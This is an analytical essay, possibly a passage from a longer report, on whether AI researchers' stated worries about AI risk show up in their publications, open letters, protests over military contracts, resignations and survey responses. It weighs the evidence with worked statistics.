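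Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Their coding rules exaggerate this gap because mentions of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. That rule is harder to use as an explanation for the results on race. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Race was not a substantial topic in any of the 91 safety papers that tested models for harm or trustworthiness, a category that explicitly included biased outputs. The models used to code the papers were given only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race in the body of a paper.

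### Who writes with whom

Safety and ethics could have grown closer as both produced more papers, but Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same category. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were to others in ethics. For every 100 ties between the two sides, these shares imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and

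(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly and leaves no ties for people who work on both subjects, yet 51% of the researchers in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each one to a side. The 83% is still far above the roughly 50% expected from random pairing between two groups of similar size, but it probably makes the field look more divided than it is.

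Roytburg and Miller argue that a few well-connected people link the safety and ethics communities. The most connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence comes from co-authorship in general, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, a modest but real gap.

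### New papers and changed minds

An increase in safety papers could mean that established researchers became worried and changed subject, that new people entered the field, or that the same people found it easier to get money for safety research. Funders such as Coefficient Giving pay for much work on advanced AI, and a grant can change what someone studies without changing what they believe. As language models spread, researchers also had something new to test. A student who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can publish a safety paper without having any view about the long-term future.

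Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 78% had contributed to only one paper on safety or ethics. Much of the literature therefore comes from people who were new to these subjects or worked on them only briefly. The count does not distinguish students publishing for the first time from experienced researchers trying a new topic. Researchers could tell them apart by looking up what each first-time safety author had published before. The growth would reflect established researchers changing direction if most had long records in other areas of machine learning, and mainly recruitment of new researchers if most had no earlier papers.

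## Open letters, protests and resignations

Practitioners have also made their concerns public by signing open letters, protesting against their employers' contracts and resigning. In 2015, thousands of people called for research to make AI beneficial. By 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies were asking for the means to slow its development. But signature counts are a poor measure of how far opinion moved, because they depend on what a letter asks for and how risky it is to sign, and some people sign letters whose main argument they reject.

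### Two letters in 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER. The count on the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) later reached 11,251. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of DeepMind. Yann LeCun of Facebook, who later became a well-known critic of the idea that AI threatens human survival, also signed. The letter was easy for him to sign because it referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction.

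On 15 January Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a $10 million donation for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Few later letters got results so quickly, probably because few asked for something a single donor could provide.

At the opening of a major conference in July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), they warned of an arms race and compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They also wanted to protect their profession, fearing that colleagues who built such weapons would "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI.

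According to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed by January 2016. Researchers made up about 15% of the signatories.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) credits such campaigning with getting autonomous weapons onto the agenda of international arms talks, though it had not produced a ban. A smaller protest in April 2018 had a faster effect. Fifty people promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university, which unlike a government depended on the goodwill of other researchers, soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons.

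### Google staff and Project Maven

The best-known protest by technology workers began in April 2018, when Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, a military contract. They asked him to cancel it and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", according to the Software Ethics Casebook. They responded to the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work by saying that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018).

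Belfield puts the number of signatories at 3,000. About a dozen employees resigned in May, and more than a thousand AI researchers signed a letter of support. Gray (2018) also reported the resignations, in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. In response to the protests, Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it withdrew from the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. But the Pentagon still got its software, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the Maven work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

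Google staff wrote another open letter that year, against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Two employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter complained that opposing one bad project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### Why activism worked

Belfield offers two explanations for these successes. The first is that AI researchers form an epistemic community, a group with recognised authority in its subject. They attended the same conferences, had access to executives and officials, and campaigned before governments and companies had settled their positions. Belfield thought this influence might shrink as the issues became more familiar and more political.

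The second explanation is that AI workers had bargaining power. Companies could not easily replace skilled ones, and paid even inexperienced specialists between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. An engineer with savings and other job offers risks less by threatening to leave. Google also depended on consumers' goodwill, so it was more vulnerable to bad publicity than a company such as Palantir, which sells mainly to large clients. But workers' power was limited because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

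Both explanations are plausible, but Belfield developed them from a handful of cases, mostly successful ones. In the same year, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote letters against work for American immigration agencies but won no clear victory. Those companies also needed scarce engineers and cared about their reputations, so bargaining power alone can't have been enough.

Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. AI workers may have been more principled, but they could also have found it easier to get another job.

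### The pause letter and the people who signed it

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stresses that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of existing products. The labs did not pause, but the letter started a wide public argument.

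For their course paper *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought the letter's request and the reasons given for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

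Signatories who had doubts about the letter signed it because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and famous names would attract attention. Some hoped to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others mainly wanted the public to take notice.

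Their own worries included false information, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power. Several objected to releasing systems that nobody fully understood. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), said civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it. A few feared extinction. The software researcher James Koppel thought even a 1% chance of it was reason not to develop more powerful AI.

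Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was tiny and biased. They wrote to almost every early signatory from MIT, and their interviewees included a psychiatry professor and legal scholars as well as AI researchers. They also don't report how many people held each view. But a few dozen people are enough to show that a signature doesn't prove agreement with a letter's main argument. Counting every signatory as a believer in existential risk would have overestimated how common that belief was.

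The number of people who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 signatories within two months, but the institute later listed 31,810 on its website.

### The extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety avoided some of this ambiguity by publishing a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Time pointed out that the pause letter had lacked support from the most powerful people at AI companies.

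Because the statement was a single sentence, its signatures are better evidence of belief in a real danger than signatures on a longer letter, which people can sign while disagreeing with most of it. They don't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was, since someone who put the chance at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%. The statement also named no policy and didn't commit signatories to delaying products, which helps explain why company leaders who would not endorse a pause could support it.

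### From the right to warn to a call for prohibition

In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against people who went public after other routes failed. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, according to TechRepublic. In the preceding weeks OpenAI had drawn criticism for exit agreements that threatened former staff with the loss of equity.

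Only 13 people signed, far fewer than signed the 2023 letters. But they were criticising their current or recent employers, and asking for changes those companies could make at once. Signing was much riskier for a current employee than signing the pause letter had been for a professor.

The next major letter, issued by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It eventually drew more than 134,000 signatures, by the institute's count. The institute's newsletter listed Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Kate Bush among the signatories.

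Very few signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement came from the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in senior leadership. The one chief executive it lists is Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI. Lab employees had an obvious reason not to sign, since a prohibition on superintelligence could end their employer's main project.

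### Military work in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The US government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks.

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their own leaders to keep to the same two limits as Anthropic. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget later reported more than 450 in total, with about half the signatories giving their names, and the total approached 900 by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Dean then joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting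 Anthropic.

The results were mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so staff were not the only source of pressure. Google later let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against that deal, a number that later rose to about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

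Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told *Fortune* that staff had lost influence since 2018 because layoffs had weakened them and companies thought AI might replace engineers. Google had also made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had listed such mailing lists and chat rooms among activists' tools, and had warned that activists would lose power if companies could replace them more easily.

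Other changes could also explain the different outcome. The 2026 letter had about a third as many signatures as the one against Maven, partly because some employees had not heard about the deal. Google had removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, so its leaders had changed their position well before the protest. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had also accepted similar terms. Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these changes mattered.

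### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the governance and technical tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then move too fast for humans to understand or control, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

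The signatories therefore wanted the ability to slow development later, not an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. News reports sometimes blurred this distinction. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story published by KSL, described the statement as a call to regulate AI and slow its pace.

Individual signatories went further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. Sutskever and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had also signed the January 2015 research letter, so some signatories had publicly expressed concern about AI more than a decade earlier.

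akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which a GitHub user saved on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories. By September there were 1,386. The table compares the launch figures with the number of current staff who had signed the call for prohibition nine months earlier.

| Company | Prohibition call, 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
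| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 (DeepMind only) | 191 |

The number of signatories from these companies rose from 15 to 1,054, about seventyfold. The increase is not a reliable measure of how many more employees had become worried, because an engineer who opposes a ban can easily support research into ways of slowing down. Senior executives had also signed the 2026 statement, which made signing safer for everyone else.

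### What share of staff signed

A thousand signatures could represent most of a small company or a tiny part of a large one. The share is

share who signed = signatories / staff

Anthropic's headcount is hard to find, but 1,334 of its staff responded to its August 2026 survey, so it had at least about that many employees. The share who signed at launch was therefore no more than about 533 / 1,334, or 40%. If only a third of the staff had answered the survey, Anthropic would have had about 4,000 employees and the share would be 13%. Both percentages are slightly too high because the list of signatories includes at least one consultant.

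Amazon gives a very different result. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta supplied 1,116 of the 1,134 names, leaving 18 for all other companies. Fortune (2025) put Amazon's corporate workforce at 350,000 in an article about a separate open letter, written by Amazon employees, on the harms of AI. Even if all 18 had worked at Amazon, they would have been 0.005% of its corporate staff, or about one in 19,000. But most of those staff do not develop frontier AI, so we can infer almost nothing from this share about AI researchers at Amazon. A better denominator would be the number of people who work on advanced models, which companies seldom publish.

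Even an exact share would not reveal what the other employees thought. If *s* is the share who signed and *q* is the share of non-signatories who agree with the request, then

total support = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

assuming that every signatory agrees. If 40% of Anthropic's staff signed, a majority supported the request as long as at least 17% of the others agreed with it. If 13% signed, at least 42% of the others would have to agree. Nobody has measured *q*, and some employees may have refused to sign because they found the request too weak.

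The signatures set a minimum for how many employees supported the statement. Even if Anthropic had 4,000 employees, about one in eight signed publicly or anonymously on the first day, so concern about the pace of AI extended beyond a few dissidents. It is not possible to conclude the same about Google, where 191 people signed, without knowing how many of its staff work on AI.

### Resignations over safety

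Several people who resigned from frontier labs have explained why. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that he had left OpenAI that year because he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He wanted independent oversight, and he wanted scientists and the public to have a say in decisions that put everyone at risk (Saunders, 2024).

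Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, left in May 2024. VentureBeat reported that their departures added to doubts about the company's safety practices. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. Both continued building advanced AI, Leike at Anthropic and Sutskever at a new company he started, so their resignations are evidence that they distrusted OpenAI rather than that they thought nobody should do such work.

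Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over its Pentagon deal. Kalinowski said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". These concerns were about how people would use AI and how quickly the company had decided, rather than about losing control of the technology.

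The resignation that attracted the most attention came on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon argued that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

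Earlier resigners had given similar warnings, but this time senior colleagues who still worked at the company publicly agreed. Nolan (2026) emphasised this difference in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of these colleagues, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" but put the chance at under 10% over the next decade. His wording may sound more alarming than a survey figure, but his estimate is compatible with the 5% median among ESPAI's conference authors, though their question did not cover the same period.

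Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Paul Christiano, an AI safety pioneer, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Within a week, the heads of frontier AI companies were also calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

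### Company interest and personal cost

A sceptic might say that AI companies benefit from these warnings. A government scheme that binds every company would help one that wants to slow down but fears its rivals, and talk of immense danger also advertises an immensely powerful product. *Pacing the Frontier* fits this account fairly well. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. An employee who signs a statement alongside the chief executive takes little risk, and may even feel some pressure to sign.

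The letters on military work are much harder to explain this way. Google's employees were asking their company to turn down a valuable customer. Nearly 900 people from Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", compared with 521 from the same companies on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*. Another 252 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by September, but even if they all worked at Google or OpenAI, the two companies' total would be only 773. Employees will evidently sign letters that their employers have not endorsed, although OpenAI's public support for Anthropic's limits at the time may have made "We Will Not Be Divided" feel safer to sign.

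The share of signatories who withhold their names roughly indicates how dangerous they think signing is. All the current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter withheld their names, as did about half the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" and 24% (267 of 1,134) of those of *Pacing the Frontier* at launch. The decline fits the view that company approval made signing easier, but nearly a quarter still stayed anonymous even though their bosses had signed. Some may have feared online abuse rather than their managers.

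A statement can serve a company's interests and still express its employees' sincere fears. Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later, so at least one signature came from someone willing to give up a job. There is no comparable evidence for most of the other signatories. Resigning is also a smaller sacrifice for some people than for others, since a well-known researcher such as Leike can move to a rival lab, while a junior engineer may struggle to find another job in the field.

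## Whether stated concern predicts behaviour

Practitioners who say they are worried about AI often keep building it. Psychologists have found that intentions predict behaviour only moderately well, and worrying about something is further from action than intending to act. Many technologists report that they have objected to a project or left a job on ethical grounds, but they are recalling this from memory, and nobody had recorded their views beforehand.

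### How well intentions predict action

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier reviews, covering 422 studies in which researchers measured people's intentions and later measured their behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, give the average correlation as 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for:

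0.53² ≈ 0.28

A correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour means that intentions account for about 28% of the variation in what people do. If half of a group intended to act and half of the group did act, that correlation would mean that roughly three-quarters of those who intended to act did so, along with roughly a quarter of those who did not intend to.

A correlation doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour, so Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ), but raised behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group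 and did more of the behaviour than about 64%, where 50% would mean the treatment had no effect.

Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who intend to act and then don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* puts the gap for exercise at 48% and attributes it to such people. According to Sheeran and Webb, people are more likely to carry out an intention if it stays stable, the action is easy, and they feel morally obliged to act or expect to regret doing nothing. An engineer who objects to a harmful product may well feel morally obliged to resign, but doing so is rarely easy.

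Surveys of concern about AI should predict behaviour less well than these figures suggest. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions are a better guide to behaviour than attitudes or beliefs about how likely and severe a risk is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has stated a belief about a risk but may not intend to act on it. Many of the behaviours they reviewed are also personal habits, such as exercising or taking medication, which don't require a manager's agreement.

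### What technologists say they would do

A code of ethics might help if people fail to act because they are unsure what their profession expects. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 written scenarios. One was about whether to copy company data to a personal drive to work at home.

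The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. But with about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more among them. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to a general appeal, not whether ethical messages work at all.

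One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced diesel cars' pollution only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) would have written test-evading software, although 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Of the 63 students, 12 would have written it, and none of those 12 mentioned the scandal afterwards, though 19 other students did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of similar cases in the news might influence them, but students who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

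In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked AI professionals about a choice they might really face, whether to work on AI projects funded by the Defense Department. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 people at American companies and received 160 responses (4%). About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on such projects, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a second survey, which also found most technology professionals willing to do defence work.

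Each respondent also read about one of five imaginary defence contracts, chosen at random, that their employer was considering. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 42% of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat. The percentages are rough because the groups were small, but chance would not easily explain such a wide gap.

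When asked what they would do if their employer bid for the contract, 36% of all respondents said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid it. The least popular choices were joining a public protest, speaking out publicly, and resigning or threatening to. In Zhang's 2019 survey, 31% of those asked about autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to. The two results are compatible because a headset is much less alarming than a weapon that picks its own targets, and three of the five CSET contracts were unrelated to combat.

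Almost all of CSET's respondents said they regularly thought about the possible consequences of the technology they worked on, but only 17% said they always knew who funded their projects. An engineer with firm views about military funding can fail to act on them because they don't know where the money comes from.

Developers in another survey were more open about their willingness to comply. For *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked what developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help a government watch its citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate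 the matter.

The sample was not random and was not limited to people who work on AI. The 74% may also include people who would object and then build the feature. But refusing in a questionnaire carries no risk, and people usually like to appear principled. If the sample is at all typical, the share who would comply under real pressure is probably higher than the survey found.

### What technologists remember doing

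Technologists look more willing to act when they describe what they have done in the past. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports a survey of 1,010 UK technology workers, commissioned by the British think tank Doteveryone in early 2019. Of these workers, 287 had seen a decision about a technology that they felt could harm people or society. About 51% of the 287 raised the matter with colleagues, 47% went to a manager or the human resources department, 29% reported it to an outside body, and 10% did nothing.

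The survey also gives separate figures for people who work in AI, including the departures that Belfield cited.

| | All technology workers | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a potentially harmful decision | 28% | 59% |
| Left a company as a result, among those who saw one | 18% | 27% |
| Left a company as a result, among all workers | 5% | 16% |
| Got a satisfactory resolution, among those who reported a concern | 79% | 93% |

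Miller and Coldicutt don't give the number of AI workers in the sample, so the second column may depend on very few people. In that column, 93% of the AI workers who reported a concern got a satisfactory resolution, yet 27% of those who had seen a potentially harmful decision quit, which is more than the high resolution rate would suggest. Some may have left without reporting anything, or had one concern resolved and quit over another. People may also remember their departure as more principled than it was, since low pay or a bad manager can contribute to the decision.

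The share who went to a manager or human resources (47%) is well above the share of Bay Area developers who said they would refuse or escalate (26%), but this doesn't mean that people are braver than they expect to be. The British question covered any potentially harmful decision, including the release of a poorly tested product, which is fairly safe to report. People who noticed a problem and kept quiet may also be more likely to have forgotten it.

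*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives more detailed accounts. The researchers surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them, asking whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on and what they had done. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

Engineers found small problems much easier to resolve than large ones. One interviewee pointed out an error in simulations for construction cranes, and the company, nervous after several serious accidents, investigated and found a mistake in the data. On another project, the same engineer warned that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance, and suggested adding a third response that would send borderline cases for checking. The client said she didn't care, and a manager threatened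 to fire the engineer, who then quit. An interviewee at a payday lender objected to the whole business but saw no point in complaining, because the only remedy was for the founders to close the company.

Others resisted in ways their employers may never have noticed. An engineer who had to build a system for getting past spam filters deliberately made it work badly. Another, worried that a facial identification project would lead to surveillance, told management the team was too understaffed for it and steered the project towards checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Several people turned down job offers or dropped out of interviews.

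These accounts can't establish how common such actions are. Widder and colleagues recruited through social media, message boards, channels devoted to software ethics and the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In a post on that blog, *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, Widder (2022) told engineers that they could "vote with our feet" and invited them to take a survey about ethical concerns. So some respondents had probably just read advice to leave jobs that troubled them. People with a dramatic story also had more reason to reply than people who had done nothing.

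### Actions that outsiders can observe

*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers. Such records depend less on what individuals choose to remember, but they leave out equally worried workers who did nothing. Measuring a gap between concern and action requires data on both groups.

During Google's dispute over Project Maven, about one person resigned for every 250 who signed the letter, a far lower rate than the 31% in Zhang's survey. This rough comparison may exaggerate how much the survey overestimates resignations. Google gave way within about two months, so most signatories never had to decide whether to leave. Zhang's question was also about autonomous weapons, and the 31% includes people who would only threaten to resign.

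Counting resignations misses people who act on their concerns earlier, such as a student who turns down an offer from a frontier lab on ethical grounds. If the most worried people stay away or leave quickly, the remaining staff will differ less in how worried they are. Concern could then seem to have little effect on who resigns, even if it strongly affects who takes a job there.

### Why people may not act on a concern

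Many concerns disappear in product teams before anyone has to openly object. Even an engineer who persists may have no power to change the product. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who had to add location tracking to an app that employees used on their own phones. The engineer proposed turning off the tracking whenever employees left the work site. The manager shared the privacy concern but rejected the solution as too much work.

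Leaving a job requires money. Asked in the survey what had made it harder to act, one person answered "Money", and others mentioned families who depended on them. One interviewee had received a life insurance payment after a parent's death and no longer needed the salary. Immigration rules make leaving harder for many others. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a coordinated work stoppage, notes that people in the United States on visas such as the H-1B, for skilled workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. It also cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied abroad, though some of these people now have citizenship or permanent residence.

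Some people fear for their career prospects after leaving an employer. One of Widder's interviewees raised a concern at an aid organisation, and a director told them that the aid sector was small and their career in it was more or less over. Some engineers also found it harder to confront a boss they liked, and one said working remotely had made it easier to object.

Staff at AI start-ups may also hold equity, a share in the company that can be worth far more than their salary. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, disclosed in 2024, former employees could lose their equity if they did not accept terms that barred them from disparaging the company. People bound by such terms can still resign, but they can't explain why. Outsiders then see an ordinary change of job and underestimate how much people's concerns affect their behaviour.

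Researchers could test some of these explanations against each other. If visas keep people quiet, employees should become more likely to object or leave after they get permanent residence. If equity matters most, they should become more likely to do so once they can sell their shares. If neither event makes a difference, the more likely reason is a lack of power or a belief that leaving would be wrong.

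Some researchers who worry about extinction stay in their jobs for reasons consistent with their beliefs. The stoppage proposal refers to an essay by Daniel Eth on why they don't quit. Some think their own work is not dangerous, and others think the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but expects AI to cure most diseases can keep working without contradicting themselves.

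### Doing more good by staying

Other practitioners do think their employer is taking unacceptable risks, but believe they can do more good by staying. They reason that if a worried researcher resigns, the company will hire someone who may care less about safety, and the work will continue with one fewer person to object when decisions are made.

This argument depends on quantities that people seldom spell out. Let *p* be the chance that the person's presence prevents some harm and *H* the size of that harm. Let *W* be the extra harm that the person's own work does compared with a replacement's, and *E* the good that the person could do in another job. Staying does more good if

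*p* × *H* > *W* + *E*

A 1% chance of preventing an accident that would kill 10,000 people saves 100 lives on average. Staying would then be right only if *W* and *E* added up to less than 100 lives. *W* is larger for an unusually talented researcher, because a replacement would make slower progress, and *E* is probably larger too.

The argument therefore works best for people who would be hard to replace as critics, even though others could do their technical work. Such people may exist, since an engineer's replacement could be equally skilled but much less concerned about safety. But companies tend to listen most to the people they least want to lose, who are the ones whose work speeds up development the most.

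Widder and colleagues heard mixed accounts of whether refusing to do work stops it. One person turned down a contract on ethical grounds, learned that the company had hired someone else, and thought it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. Another left a project that aimed to identify customers likely to take on unsustainable debt, and believed that nobody remaining could finish it. A third resigned and heard that the client had then cancelled the project. Resignations seem most likely to stop projects with only one or two capable developers, which makes them a less promising way to stop work at a large frontier lab.

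An employee could also try to gain influence through promotion. One of Widder's interviewees thought this was possible, but that a person would have to compromise their ideals "quite heavily" to reach a leadership position. Just under half of the CSET respondents who were asked about the benefits of defence work chose the ability to influence the Defense Department. They may have sincerely hoped to do so, but the questionnaire had no question about whether anyone had succeeded.

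The belief is also convenient, because it gives people a reason to keep a well-paid and interesting job. To find out whether it is a rationalisation, an outside researcher could ask employees to write down, in confidence, what they expect to change by staying, by when, and what would persuade them to leave. The researcher would follow up after that date. If employees had changed nothing and their own conditions for leaving had been met, those who meant the argument seriously should leave, or at least become less confident in it, while those who were rationalising would be more likely to find a new reason to stay. The difference would be clearest in a large group, since any one person might have a good reason for changing their mind.

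Even then, the test would show only why people hold the belief. A person's motive for staying, whether money or sincere concern, doesn't determine whether they prevent an accident. To find out whether staying works, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of similar projects where objectors stayed and where they left.

### A pledge to stop together

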